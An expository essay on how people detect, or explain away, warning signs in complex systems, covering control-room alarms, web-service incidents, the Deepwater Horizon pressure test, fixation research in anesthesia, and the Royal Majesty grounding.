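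At another point in the start-up, a reading began to oscillate, and the reactor operator stopped raising the power. An instrument technician thought the oscillation might be an artifact, because small variations in a very low flow of water can produce false values. He suggested raising the power by 5% to increase the flow. His explanation treated the oscillation as harmless, much like the explanations people use to preserve a mistaken frame, but the crew could test it. If he was right, the oscillation should stop once the flow rose.

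Finally, operators find out what work is under way so that they know which odd readings to expect. They get this information from the previous shift, the logbook and the technicians. *Human-system Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (2026), a guide for the control room of a particle accelerator, assigns this task to "machine coordinators", who know which machines need maintenance or are undergoing it and help the operators interpret alarms. Coordinators may also learn from a recurring alarm that a machine needs repair.

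The research later moved to a more modern plant, with more automation and more computer displays. *How do operators monitor a complex, dynamic work domain?* (Vicente, Roth and Mumaw, 2001) examines the effect of control-room technology. *More About Operator Monitoring under Normal Operations* reports that the team watched 11 operators at the modern plant for about 88 hours. These operators managed their workload to keep it within what they could handle, and they needed more knowledge of the interface itself. Unlike a gauge fixed to a wall, a reading on a computer may be several screens away, and an operator who doesn't call up the screen won't see the change.

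This fieldwork is good evidence that operators work hard at monitoring, and that a control room designed for people who sit and wait will not suit them. It is weaker evidence that their strategies succeed, because nobody could count the problems that went unnoticed. The interviews about expert nurses had the same limitation.

### The alarm problem

An alarm is supposed to direct a person's attention to something they have not noticed. But one fault in a plant can disturb everything connected to it, so the most alarms tend to go off when operators have the least attention to spare. Engineers call this an alarm flood. In the first few minutes of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, more than 100 alarms went off. David Woods, who co-wrote the problem-detection review with Klein, used the phrase "the alarm problem" in the title of a 1995 paper on how alarms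 direct attention.

Herdt and colleagues distinguish false alarms from nuisance alarms, which may be accurate but give the operator no useful information. The low-flow alarm on a dismantled pump is a nuisance alarm, and a more accurate flow sensor would not help because the reading is already correct. Both kinds lead operators to discount alarms.

Engineers can remove some nuisance alarms by changing the rule that triggers them. If a high-temperature alarm is set to go off at 80°C and the temperature wavers between 79°C and 81°C, the alarm will go off every time the temperature rises past 80°C. If engineers program it to reset only when the temperature has fallen to 77°C, it will go off once. This 3°C gap is called a dead-band. Engineers can also make the alarm wait a few seconds before sounding, although this delays warnings of real faults too. The Brazilian plant lacked state-based alarms,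 which have different limits for start-up, normal operation and shutdown.

Another approach is to group alarms that usually occur together. Herdt and colleagues describe an analysis of a three-day alarm flood, which found that two main alarms would have been enough, and another method that cut alarms on helicopter flights by 80%. These figures measure how much repetition an alarm system contains, but not whether people detect more faults once the repetition is removed. A grouping based on past floods may also hide the one alarm that makes the next flood different.

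Alarms can also be graded by how likely a fault is, as Robert Sorkin and colleagues proposed in 1988. The 585 alarms in the earlier example, 90 of them real, could be split into 159 red alarms, 60 of them real, and 426 yellow ones, 30 of them real. A red alarm would then be right 38% of the time and a yellow one 7% of the time. Operators would hear just as many alarms but would know which to check first. They might also stop checking the yellow ones, which here include a third of the faults the system caught. The colored score in the CONCERN trial works on the same principle, though the researchers did not compare it with a simple on-off alert.

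Herdt and colleagues tried quieting the alarms that a person already expects. In their experiment, 24 engineering students, most with little or no experience of industrial operations, watched clips of a simulated plant and clicked on any reading they expected to set off an alarm within four seconds. At the same time, they had to keep the water in a tank between 20% and 60% of its capacity. An eye tracker recorded where they looked. If a student had looked at a reading at least twice in the few seconds before its alarm, and the reading met a further condition, the alarm appeared as a yellow outline without the usual chime. The experimenters tested three versions of that condition. Depending on the version, the reading had to be near its limit, fluctuating unpredictably, or on a trend that would take it past its limit.

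The students preferred all three versions to the standard alarm, but none of the versions significantly improved their control of the tank. The quieted alarms tended to be ones the student had correctly predicted, so eye tracking gave some indication of what students expected. But whether someone has looked at a reading is a poor guide to whether they understand it. The trainee nurse looked at four falling temperatures and drew the wrong conclusion, and a system that quieted the fifth warning because she had seen the others would have made matters worse.

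### Seeing events in a stream of data

Most alarms go off when one value crosses one limit, but much of what experts notice has a different form. Klaus Christoffersen, David Woods and the anesthesiologist George Blike studied how experts pick out events in changing data. They adapted a method from the psychologist Darren Newtson, who had asked people to watch a film of someone's behavior and press a button whenever one meaningful action ended and another began. In the adapted version, experienced practitioners mark the events they see in a record of data from their own field. The researchers can then ask what made each moment an event.

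Anesthesia shows why this differs from watching for limits. A patient's blood pressure often falls after the anesthetic takes effect, and the anesthesiologist may expect this and let it pass. Suppose it falls further than she wants and she gives a drug to raise it. If the pressure still hasn't changed two minutes later, the lack of response matters a great deal. An alarm with a fixed limit would either have gone off during the expected fall or stayed silent throughout. To notice the lack of response, she needs to know what she did, when, and what should have followed.

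Displays can make such patterns easier to see by showing recent history alongside the present value. The need is greatest after an interruption, when people have to work out what has changed. *Getting Back Up to Speed* (St. John and Smallman, 2006) reviews experiments in which people watched a map of aircraft for significant changes, such as a plane turning inbound or speeding up. They missed 30% of these changes even when watching continuously, and after interruptions of 30 seconds or two minutes they missed up to 48% of the changes that had occurred in the meantime. In a related experiment, participants overestimated how well they could detect changes without help and underestimated how useful an automatic aid would be.

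St. John and Smallman argue that a realistic, up-to-date picture is not enough, because a person comparing the present map with the earlier one has to remember the earlier one, and people store much less of a scene than they think. They recommend their own design, CHEX (Change History EXplicit), in which the computer detects changes and people decide which to examine first. They found that simply adding pop-up alerts did little to help. In another experiment, fading the symbols for less threatening aircraft substantially improved performance. Fading reduces noise, as plant operators do for themselves, but it depends on the computer correctly judging which aircraft are less threatening.

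Extra information can also slow people down. *Investigating Cognitive Load in Energy Network Control Rooms* cites work by Dadashi and colleagues in which alarm episodes with a lot of information took longer to resolve than those with little. The harder episodes may have produced more information, but a designer still can't assume that adding another chart will help operators.

In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) added support to a simulated control room in stages. They had 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, run a simulated formaldehyde plant, divided into four groups of 23. The first group had an ordinary alarm system. The second had the less critical alarms filtered out. The third had the filtered alarms and read its procedures on screen instead of on paper, and the fourth had all this plus an AI system that offered advice. Each participant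 faced three faults, two of which involved the pressure in a methanol tank. The third came with an alarm flood and threatened to overheat the reactor, and participants had to keep the plant running for 18 minutes while a field worker was assumed to be fixing the cause.

The researchers also examined whether they could use a plant's ordinary records to tell when an operator was likely to respond wrongly. The simulator logged how quickly people reacted, how many procedures they opened and how they dealt with alarms, and some of these measures helped to predict whether they would succeed. A control room could collect such data without asking anyone to wear an eye tracker. But the logs don't show whether operators understand what is happening, since an operator can press a button to acknowledge an alarm without knowing what the alarm means. Much of the research on AI for nuclear plants has concentrated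 on classifying the fault correctly, and less of it has examined how operators can use the answer during an emergency.

### Engineers who watch web services

Engineers who run large websites face a similar problem, but they change the system themselves, sometimes hundreds of times a day. Researchers have reconstructed several incidents from the chat messages the engineers sent at the time, supplemented by interviews.

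In one incident, an automated alert woke a search engineer before dawn. Search was slow, as were the website, the cache of frequently used data, and the engineers' monitoring charts. Some of the team suspected the cache and others the network. Early on, they switched to another group of servers, which did not help. A network engineer with access to better measurements then found unusually heavy traffic on the connection between the company's two data centers.

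About an hour into the incident, someone remembered that colleagues had changed the backup process earlier that week. Each data center had stored its own backups, but now each sent them to the other over the connection that the website also needed. The change had caused no trouble for days because the large backup ran only once a week. The engineers learned promptly from the alert that something was wrong, but they took much longer to find the cause because nobody had linked the change to that night's symptoms the way a plant operator links a strange reading to the morning's maintenance.

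In the other incident, a small share of users' requests was disappearing, too small to reach the thresholds that set off the standard alarms, and the ordinary logs showed no errors. A product engineer noticed only because a custom email alert reported failed connections. Like the operators with their homemade early alarms, the engineers had added a signal that the standard system didn't provide.

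The team suspected a new rule that diverted a little traffic to test machines. They removed the test machines, but the errors continued. A network engineer then found an older rule on the same servers. The new rule had apparently reactivated the old one, which was sending requests to a machine that no longer existed. The system normally checked that a server was working before sending it traffic, but these rules bypassed the check. When the engineer deleted both rules, the errors stopped. The team had several theories about why the new rule had reactivated the old one but did not agree on an explanation.

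## The Deepwater Horizon pressure test: a warning seen and explained away

On the evening of 20 April 2010, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, agreed on an explanation for a strange pressure reading but did not fix the fault. Less than two hours later the well blew out, and the explosion and fire killed 11 people.

Lawyers for the presidential commission on the disaster reconstructed the evening from recorded pressures, testimony and notes of BP's own interviews. Their *Chief Counsel's Report* describes a crew that noticed the warning and discussed it at length. BP was in charge of the well and had two "well site leaders" on the rig, Bob Kaluza and Don Vidrine, who worked alternate shifts. Another company, Transocean, supplied the drilling crew.

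### What the test was for

BP had finished drilling the Macondo well and planned to leave it sealed until another rig could prepare it for production. Cement at the bottom had to keep out the oil and gas in the surrounding rock. The weight of the drilling mud in the well had also been holding them back, but the crew was about to replace much of the mud with seawater, which is lighter. The well would then depend on the cement to keep the oil and gas out.

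Earlier that day the crew had raised the pressure inside parts of the well and checked that it stayed up. The well passed these tests, but they did not test the cement at the bottom. Only a negative pressure test could do that. In this test the crew lowers the pressure inside the well below the pressure outside and checks whether anything leaks in.

The crew pumps seawater down the drill pipe, which pushes the mud out of the upper part of the well. Next they close the annular preventer, a thick rubber ring that seals the space around the pipe, so the mud above it no longer presses on the well below. They open the pipe at the rig and "bleed" it, letting fluid run out until the pressure falls to zero. Then they close the pipe and wait. If the cement is sound, the pressure stays at zero, and a rise means something is entering the well.

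The written instructions contained almost none of this. In one procedure, the only instruction was to conduct the test. Nobody had written down what pressures or volumes to expect, what would count as a pass, or what to do if the test failed. Kaluza later admitted that they had not discussed what to do in that case either. The firefighter with the "egg timer" in his mind had at least decided beforehand how long he would tolerate a lack of progress.

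### The readings

The table compares what the crew saw with what they should have seen. The kill line is a separate pipe from the rig to the well, and the riser is the wide pipe that connects the rig to the wellhead on the seabed.

| Time | What the crew saw | What they should have seen |
|---|---|---|
| 4:53 p.m. | 2,325 psi (pounds per square inch) on the drill pipe after they closed the rubber ring | About 700 psi less |
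| 4:55 p.m. | Drill pipe and kill line both at 1,250 psi, then 1,400 and 645 once both were open to the well | The same pressure in both |
| 4:58 p.m. | Drill pipe would not go below 260 psi, then climbed to 1,262 | A fall to zero and no rise |
| 5:10 p.m. | Fluid level dropping in the riser | A steady level |
| 5:26 p.m. | 15 barrels flowed out; pressure fell to zero, then climbed to 773 psi | Three to five barrels and no rise |
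| From 5:53 p.m. | Pressure fell to about zero, then climbed to 1,400 psi over 30 to 40 minutes | No rise |

When the fluid level dropped, the crew shone a flashlight down the riser and realized that fluid was leaking past the rubber ring. They tightened the ring and topped up the riser with mud. The leak could have accounted for the earlier readings, so they had some reason to think they had solved the problem. But the pressure rose again after the repair. With the ring sealed, only a failure of the cement could explain both the rise and the extra fluid. The crew had run into a difficulty that Klein and colleagues list in their scheme of faults and symptoms, in which people attribute every symptom to the first fault they find.

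Up to this point nobody seems to have treated the pressures as a sign of trouble. Nobody had calculated what pressures to expect, so there was little to compare the readings with. Witnesses recalled that the well site leaders and the drilling crew all saw the climb to 1,400 psi as a cause for concern. They then talked themselves out of that concern.

### The bladder effect

Jason Anderson, the Transocean "toolpusher" who supervised the drilling, attributed the pressure to the heavy mud in the riser. He said the mud was pressing down on the rubber ring, which was passing the pressure on to the well below. He called this the "bladder effect" and told the well site leaders it happened all the time. Dewey Revette, the driller, said he had seen it too. Lee Lambert, a BP trainee, asked how it worked and accepted the answer.

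Every industry expert the investigators consulted told them that the bladder effect does not exist. The rig's crew also had evidence against it, because the pressure came back each time they bled the pipe. If the mud had squeezed extra pressure into the well, bleeding the pipe would have released it for good. During the start-up of the Brazilian nuclear plant, a technician also gave a harmless explanation for an odd reading, but his explanation predicted what would happen if the plant's crew increased the flow of water. Nobody on the rig seems to have asked what the bladder effect predicted.

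Vidrine, who was coming on shift, wanted another test, this time on the kill line. BP's permit specified the kill line, which gave him a formal reason, but the investigators think the 1,400 psi on the drill pipe also worried him. The crew bled the kill line to zero and watched it for 30 minutes. Hardly any fluid came out and the pressure in the line did not rise, but the drill pipe gauge still read 1,400 psi the whole time.

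Both pipes led into the same well, so the two readings could not both reflect its true pressure. Both gauges would have read zero if the well was sealed, and 1,400 if it was leaking, unless something was blocking the kill line. A leak with a blocked kill line therefore explained both readings, while a sealed well explained only the zero.

The investigators could not establish why the kill line read zero. Someone may have left a valve closed, or the line may have clogged with spacer, a fluid that crews pump between the mud and the seawater to keep them apart. BP had made this batch from leftover material designed to plug cracks in rock, because it could then dump the material at sea instead of shipping it ashore as hazardous waste. The supplier had warned that it might congeal in narrow passages. Some of the spacer had probably leaked below the rubber ring, and the crew had not flushed it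 out.

Like the nurse who distrusted a normal blood-sugar reading, the rig crew looked for a second measurement. The nurse's laboratory test could have proved her wrong, but the crew's second test could not show that the well was sealed, because a blocked line would give the same zero pressure reading as sound cement. The crew used the reassuring result to dismiss the alarming one, which they still had not explained.

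At about 7:55 p.m. the well site leaders declared the test a success and the Transocean crew agreed, according to a 2014 court opinion quoted in the law firm Morrow Sheppard's *Deepwater Horizon Retrospective, Part II*. The *Chief Counsel's Report* also describes a group decision, in which Transocean's men argued for the bladder effect explanation and BP's leaders came to accept it.

The evidence about who argued for what comes largely from BP, which has disputed with Transocean over who was responsible. The Transocean men at the center of the discussion died, and the well site leaders declined to speak to the commission's investigators. The account of the bladder effect comes from Lambert's testimony and from BP's notes from its interviews with Kaluza and Vidrine. The three BP men's accounts agree with one another, and the investigators found nothing to contradict them. Kaluza, at least,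 seems to have sincerely believed in the bladder effect, since he was still defending it to his managers a week after the blowout.

### The signs that followed

At 8:02 p.m. the crew began to replace the remaining mud with seawater. By about 8:50 the fluid in the well was too light to hold back the oil and gas, which started to flow in. Drillers call this a "kick" and usually detect it by comparing the volume they pump into the well with the volume that comes out. That evening the crew was also emptying tanks and switching the returning fluid from one pit to another, so the comparison needed extra arithmetic, and the investigators could not tell whether anyone did it. These tasks added meaningless changes to the crew's displays, of the kind that the nuclear operators in Canada worked to remove from theirs.

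At 9:01 the drill pipe pressure, which had been falling as it should, began to rise, and it gained about 100 psi in seven minutes. Joseph Keith, a contractor who monitored the data, was on a short break. When he returned, he reviewed the record and saw nothing wrong. At 9:08 the crew stopped the pumps, and fluid kept flowing out for about a minute longer than normal for that rig. Keith checked a video feed and saw no flow. Over the next six minutes the pressure rose another 250 psi, although the pumps were off. Meanwhile, the crew sent the returning fluid overboard, so it bypassed several sensors that might have revealed the kick.

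By 9:27 the pressure was about 800 psi on the kill line and about 2,500 psi on the drill pipe. The crew noticed the difference and stopped the pumps to investigate. A colleague who came in around that time found Anderson and Revette concerned but calm. Revette had a man bleed the drill pipe, and when the man closed it again, the pressure jumped by about 600 psi. They had seen the same pattern several times during the test.

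They did not do a flow check, which means looking to see whether fluid is coming out while the pumps are off. The investigators infer that the two men had either ruled out a kick or never considered one. That is understandable if they believed the test had just shown that the cement was sound. Mud spilled onto the rig floor sometime after 9:40, and the first explosion came at 9:49.

### How much of this is hindsight?

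Investigators know the outcome, which makes the important signs look more obvious than they were. Woods and Cook review the evidence for this in *Perspectives on Human Error*. In experiments Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people who had learned how an event turned out judged that outcome more likely than people who had not, even when he told them to ignore what they knew. Later work showed that warning people about this "hindsight bias" does not remove it. People also overestimate what others could have known at the time and misremember what they knew themselves.

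Knowing the outcome also affects judgments of competence. In a 1991 study by Caplan, Posner and Cheney, anesthesiologists rated the care in written cases that differed only in whether the patient came to harm. They consistently called the same care substandard if the patient was harmed and acceptable if not.

Hindsight matters most for the signs after 9 p.m. The *Chief Counsel's Report* concedes that studying a complete log is very different from watching the lines appear, and that a rise of 100 psi would have looked slight on a screen that showed only trends. Keith looked for a problem in that record and found none.

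The verdict on the 1,400 psi reading depends less on hindsight, because the people in the room singled it out themselves. Vidrine told BP's interviewers that he talked about it for so long that the crew found it funny. The rule that pressure must not build up was also part of the test before anyone knew the result. *Presidential Oil Spill Commission Releases Report from Chief Counsel, Fred Bartlit*, a press release from the chief counsel's law firm, Bartlit Beck, calls the explanations that BP's leaders accepted "facially implausible". That phrase is harder to defend as a description of how the explanations looked at the time, because two experienced drillers said they had seen the effect before.

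They may have been telling the truth as they knew it. Nobody has counted the tests on other wells in which a crew saw pressure build up, accepted an explanation and finished the job without an accident. If Anderson had been through several of those, he would have come to believe from experience that the reading was harmless. However sure he felt, his experience would not have met Kahneman and Klein's condition for trustworthy intuition, which is long practice with clear feedback.

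### Fixation and knowledge shields

Researchers call it "fixation" when people hold on to an assessment after the evidence goes against it. Véronique De Keyser and David Woods described it in 1993 from studies of operators handling real and simulated emergencies in nuclear plants, steel mills and similar settings. According to a summary by Klein and colleagues, the operators' first assessment was usually correct when they made it, or at least plausible given the little they knew. They went wrong later, when they discounted new evidence or changes in the situation.

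The crew's behavior fits fixation fairly well. They began by believing that the cement job had succeeded, as most cement jobs presumably do. According to the investigators, they then kept running tests and proposing explanations until they had convinced themselves that they were right. A fixated person may keep gathering evidence, as the crew did, but misinterpret it.

Paul Feltovich and his colleagues gave specialists in children's heart disease a "garden path" case, in which the early evidence points to one diagnosis and later evidence contradicts it. Some of the physicians protected the first diagnosis with what Feltovich's group called "knowledge shields", arguments that make a contrary finding seem harmless or irrelevant. The bladder effect worked as a knowledge shield. People who believed it could accept that the gauge was right and still deny that the reading had anything to do with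 the cement. Inventing this explanation took knowledge of mud, rubber rings and pressure that a complete novice would not have had.

Klein's group predicted that explaining away small anomalies makes people respond less to decisive evidence. If so, a crew that had seen only the 1,400 psi would have been more alarmed than one that had first seen an hour of smaller oddities. The events on the rig are weak evidence for this prediction. It concerns anomalies that people notice and explain, and the crew seems to have paid little attention to the earlier readings, apart from the leak past the rubber ring. There was also no comparison crew that saw the 1,400 psi without the earlier anomalies.

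### A blocked breathing tube

Jenny Rudolph came closer to an experiment by giving 39 doctors the same simulated emergency (Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll, 2007, *Modeling the Dynamics of Time-pressured Diagnostic Sensemaking*). The doctors were advanced anesthesia trainees from several teaching hospitals, doing simulator training required by their programs. Each took over the care of a 29-year-old woman who urgently needed her appendix removed. The patient was a computer-controlled mannequin in a fully equipped operating room.

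Soon the machine could not ventilate her properly, and her blood oxygen began to fall. An asthma attack, a collapsed lung or too little muscle relaxant could have caused this, but the doctor could find evidence against each. The patient had in fact coughed mucus into the breathing tube and partly blocked it. Too little air got through to keep her alive, and treating any other cause brought no lasting improvement.

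Rudolph recorded what the doctors said and did, then went over the video with them. She sorted the doctors into four groups. The figures come from *The Dynamics of Diagnosing* (Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll, 2008), and those in the last three columns are averages.

| Group | Doctors | Solved the breathing problem | Diagnoses considered | Times they considered their favorite | Treatment steps for a diagnosis |
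|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Fixated | 11 | 0 | 3.8 | 10.0 | 2.0 |
| Wandering | 17 | 0 | 6.1 | 5.4 | 1.5 |
| Adaptive | 9 | 7 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 3.6 |

The 11 fixated doctors settled quickly on a plausible cause and kept returning to it. Most gave the same treatment repeatedly and came to see the patient's responses as support for their diagnosis. A larger group, 17 doctors, failed in the opposite way. Rudolph called them "diagnostic vagabonds" because they moved from one idea to the next without testing any of them thoroughly. None of the 17 solved the problem, although they thought of more possibilities than the successful doctors did.

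The adaptive doctors worked through the standard steps for one diagnosis, used the results to rule it out, and moved on to another. Nine doctors identified the blocked tube and seven resolved the problem. Earlier researchers had generally advised people to avoid fixation by considering more alternatives. That advice would not have helped the wanderers, who needed to stay with one idea long enough to learn whether it was wrong.

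The difference between the groups is less clear than the table suggests. Rudolph grouped the doctors by their behavior, so the groups would be expected to differ in behavior. Each doctor also faced only one case. A doctor who fixated with this patient might have wandered with the next, so the study cannot show that people have a fixed style.

Rudolph then worked with Bradley Morrison and John Carroll on a mathematical model of how people become fixated. They assumed that the more plausible a person finds a diagnosis, the less weight the person gives to new evidence. Suppose a contrary test result would lower a doctor's confidence by 40 percentage points at full weight, and she weights it by one minus her confidence. If she is 50% sure of her diagnosis, she gives the result half weight and her confidence drops to 30%, but if she is 90% sure, she gives it a tenth of its weight and her confidence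 drops only to 86%.

This would produce the effect that Klein's group predicted if explaining away a small anomaly makes a person more confident. But the falling weight is an assumption of the model, based on earlier studies of fixation. The model therefore shows how the effect could arise, without establishing that it does. Morrison and colleagues point out that earlier research had not addressed how steeply the weight falls.

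The model also suggests that some stubbornness is useful. *The dynamics of action-oriented problem solving*, the three researchers' summary of their 2009 article, argues that confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes, can help a person solve a problem. A doctor who drops each diagnosis at the first contrary sign never takes enough steps to learn which one is right.

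### Six people and one explanation

Six men in the drill shack, the cabin from which the driller runs the rig, discussed the 1,400 psi reading. Klein (2006), in *The strengths and limitations of teams for detecting problems*, concludes that a team is not necessarily better than an individual at detecting problems. He writes that a team can watch more signs than any one member, has a wider range of expertise and viewpoints, and can divide the work. But he argues that teams also face barriers of their own, which can lower their alertness, hide early signs and confuse their attempts to understand them.

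A group is more likely to reject a wrong explanation if its members judge it independently. If each of six people has a 30% chance of rejecting it, and each thinks it through alone, the chance that at least one will reject it is 1 − 0.7⁶, or about 88%. If five adopt the view of the sixth, the chance stays at 30%. On the rig, Anderson, an experienced toolpusher, gave the most confident account, and the driller backed him up. Kaluza told BP's interviewers that if Anderson had seen the effect so many times, it must be real. That reasoning relied on Anderson's experience, so Kaluza's agreement was not an independent check on the explanation.

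It was also unclear who had to decide whether the test had passed. By industry practice, the well site leader has the final word but relies on the drilling crew's experience. The investigators suspect that the wish for consensus obscured these responsibilities. BP's well site leaders could defer to the crew's knowledge while the crew left the decision to BP.

Others on the wider team might have objected, but they either lacked the data or did not doubt the result. Neither group appears to have called the engineers on shore for advice about the test. Mark Hafle, a senior BP engineer in Houston, had the rig's data on his screen when he spoke to Vidrine just before 9 p.m. Vidrine told him that there had been issues with the test and that they had resolved them. Later, Anderson and Revette puzzled over the pressure difference but did not tell Keith, who was one flight of stairs away and had 12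 monitoring screens.

### Fresh eyes, premortems and crystal balls

Bringing in someone new is the best-supported remedy that researchers propose for fixation, although the evidence is thin. Klein and colleagues report that in the studies of plant emergencies, newcomers to the control room often detected and diagnosed problems that the crew on duty had missed. But the newcomers arrived after more data had come in, so they may have done better because they had more information as well as because they had no earlier assessment to defend. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to show both groups the same evidence.

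People new to the problem helped a little. At about 5 p.m., a Transocean executive touring the rig noticed that the drilling team seemed confused and asked two senior colleagues to stay behind. One of them then had the crew tighten the leaking ring. Vidrine, who arrived later, was the most persistent doubter and obtained a second test, but he heard the bladder effect explanation along with the reading it was supposed to explain. Hafle was also told that the matter was settled before he had a reason to look at the numbers. Newcomers are probably more useful if colleagues show them the data and ask what they make of it before offering an explanation.

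To find weaknesses in a plan, a team can hold a premortem, an exercise Gary Klein described in 1997. Before the work starts, team members imagine that the plan has failed badly, and each writes down reasons why. This makes it easier to voice a doubt, because everyone has been asked for one. Kaluza said BP's team never discussed a failed or misleading test, and they might have used a premortem to do so. Klein and his co-authors suggest only that the exercise may improve problem detection, and they cite no trial in which it did. It also takes place before there are any readings, so although it can prepare people for a warning, it cannot stop them from explaining one away.

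The "crystal ball" exercise, which Marvin Cohen and others published in 1998, is for people who have already assessed a situation. An instructor tells them that an infallible crystal ball has shown their explanation to be wrong, and asks them to find another that fits the same facts. On the rig, a leader could have asked the crew to take it as certain that the cement had failed, and to explain why the kill line still showed zero pressure. Someone would quite likely have suggested a blockage. The crew could then have flushed out the spacer and repeated the test, which the investigators say would have been simple.

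Klein and his co-authors also list this exercise as potentially useful, again without giving results. Thinking of alternatives might not be enough, since Rudolph's wanderers did that easily. The exercise will help only if people then check the new explanation against the old one. It also produces alternatives to a correct assessment just as easily, because an imaginative person can find a second explanation for almost any set of facts. A trial would therefore have to count how often people abandon a correct assessment after the exercise, as well as how often they abandon a mistaken one.

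## The grounding of the Royal Majesty: a silent failure of automation

On the night of 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran onto a sandbank about 10 miles east of Nantucket, an island off Massachusetts, while its navigation display showed it on course in a deep-water shipping lane. Unlike the crew of the Deepwater Horizon, who noticed a strange reading and talked themselves out of their concern, the ship's officers testified that none of them had noticed a sign of trouble that was on a display for more than a day.

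The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) reports that the ship was about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. None of the 1,509 people on board was injured, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

### A loose cable

The ship left Bermuda for Boston shortly after noon on 9 June. It found its position by GPS, using an antenna above the bridge. The antenna cable ran openly across the roof, where someone could trip over it, and crew members had painted over it at least twice. About 52 minutes after departure, the cable came loose at the antenna. The signal returned briefly, but from 1:12 p.m. the GPS unit received nothing for the rest of the voyage. Investigators could not establish what had loosened the cable.

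Without satellites, the unit switched automatically to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its last known position, speed and compass heading. Dead reckoning can leave out sideways drift, and a wind from the east-northeast was pushing the Royal Majesty off its route by roughly half a mile an hour. Nobody would feel such a slow drift on a ship moving forward at 14 to 19 knots.

The NTSB states that the crew failed to detect the error for more than 34 hours, which is the time from departure to grounding. But by the agency's own timings, the satellite signal was missing for about 33 of those hours.

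When the unit switched to dead reckoning, it chirped for one second, like a wristwatch alarm. It then displayed "SOL" (solution), which meant that it had no valid satellite position, and "DR" (dead reckoning), both in characters much smaller than the position itself. The unit was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch usually sat. It could also switch on a loud external alarm, but the installer had not connected one.

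The GPS unit marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot ignored the mark. Raytheon, which made the GPS unit, had assumed that any device using the data would check for it. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, had expected a GPS unit that lost its satellite signal to send blank or frozen positions. The autopilot therefore steered by the estimates as if they were satellite positions.

### Why the position alarm stayed silent

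As a safeguard, the autopilot continuously made its own dead-reckoning estimate of the ship's position and compared it with the position from the GPS unit. If the two were more than 200 meters apart, a loud alarm would sound.

This comparison worked only while the GPS unit was using satellites. Once the unit switched to dead reckoning, it took its speed and heading from the same instruments as the autopilot, so the two calculations gave practically the same answer. The table shows a simplified case in which a ship heads north for an hour and drifts half a mile west, with one comparison at the end.

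| | Satellites available | Cable loose |
|---|---|---|
| True position | 14 miles north, 0.5 west | 14 miles north, 0.5 west |
| GPS unit's position | 14 miles north, 0.5 west | 14 miles north |
| Autopilot's estimate | 14 miles north | 14 miles north |
| Difference | 0.5 miles, so the alarm sounds | None, so the alarm stays silent |

A check provides evidence only if it would probably come out differently when something is wrong. If *O* is the odds that a position is wrong before a check, the odds after the check finds agreement are

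*O* × P(agreement if wrong) / P(agreement if right).

The ship also carried Loran-C, a navigation system that used radio stations on land. The Loran-C position would almost certainly have differed from a GPS position that was 10 miles off, so a match between them would have practically ruled out such an error. The autopilot's comparison would show a match whether or not the ship had drifted, so its result did not change the odds of a drift error.

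The crew's own routine had the same weakness. The captain required his officers to plot the ship's position by hand on a paper chart every hour, but they copied the coordinates from the GPS unit, which also supplied the moving map at the console. When he visited the bridge and found that the chart and the map agreed, he was comparing the GPS unit with itself. The second pressure test on the Deepwater Horizon was uninformative for a similar reason.

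The autopilot could use GPS or Loran-C, but only one at a time, so it could not compare them. The NTSB concluded that an alarm for disagreement between the two might have prevented the accident.

### The missed chances

To plot each hourly position, an officer had to read a display that also showed "SOL" and "DR". All the officers knew what the letters meant, and the crew noticed them immediately after the grounding. The officers had seen the letters before during what they called "chopping", when the satellite signal failed for a few minutes, the radar map jumped about and the position alarm usually sounded. They had good reason to think they would know if the GPS failed, because every failure they knew of had been obvious.

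Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry, who studied aircraft automation, described this habit in 1980. They called it "primary/backup inversion" because people come to depend on the backup alarm and stop looking at the indicator it is supposed to back up.

The chief officer, who was on watch from 4 p.m., testified that he compared the GPS and Loran-C positions at 5 and 6 p.m. and found them about a mile apart. This is hard to believe, because the ship must have been well over 10 miles off course by then and investigators found no sign that Loran-C was faulty. They concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

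The master could also check the ship's position against the line of lighted buoys that marks the shipping lane to Boston. He asked the chief officer three times about the first buoy, called BA. At about 6:45 p.m. the chief officer saw an object on radar at the time, bearing and distance he expected for BA. It also matched the buoy's plotted position on the display. Glare from the setting sun kept him from seeing the buoy itself, but he thought the GPS made a sighting unnecessary. He told the master that they had passed the buoy and had detected it on radar. He did not mention that he hadn't seen it by eye, and the master didn't ask.

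The object was probably a different buoy, AR, which marked a wreck about 15 miles west-southwest of BA. For AR to appear in BA's place on the display, the ship must have been off course by nearly the same distance in the same direction. The NTSB considers this a coincidence. The chief officer had looked for evidence outside the GPS and apparently found it, but a radar echo shows only that an object is there, not which buoy it is. The two buoys' lights flashed in different patterns, so he might have identified the buoy if he had seen it clearly.

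The second officer took over at 8 p.m. and reduced the radar's range from 12 miles to 6, which later kept Nantucket off the screen. At around 8:30 the lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights. The red lights were on radio towers on Nantucket, about 30 miles from the shipping lane and not normally visible from it. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing about them. When the master came to the bridge soon afterwards, nobody mentioned the lights.

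At about 8:42 a fishing boat radioed a cruise ship in the area, giving a position about 17 miles from where the second officer thought he was. The fishermen later said they wanted to warn the ship that large cruise ships did not usually go there. Investigators thought it reasonable that the second officer did not respond, even if he heard the call, because it conveyed no urgency and the fishermen were talking among themselves in Portuguese.

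The second officer knew that he had not seen the next buoy in the lane, BB, but when the master asked about it, twice, he answered that he had. He later testified that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that perhaps the radar had not picked up the buoy. The master was asking about buoys because they could show whether the ship was really on course, but the second officer had based his answer on the GPS.

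The depth alarm would have been harder to explain away. The crew normally set it to sound at less than 3 meters of water under the keel, but it was still on the harbor setting of zero, which effectively disabled it. At the usual setting, it might have warned the second officer up to 40 minutes before the grounding. He could also have displayed the depth at his console by pressing a button.

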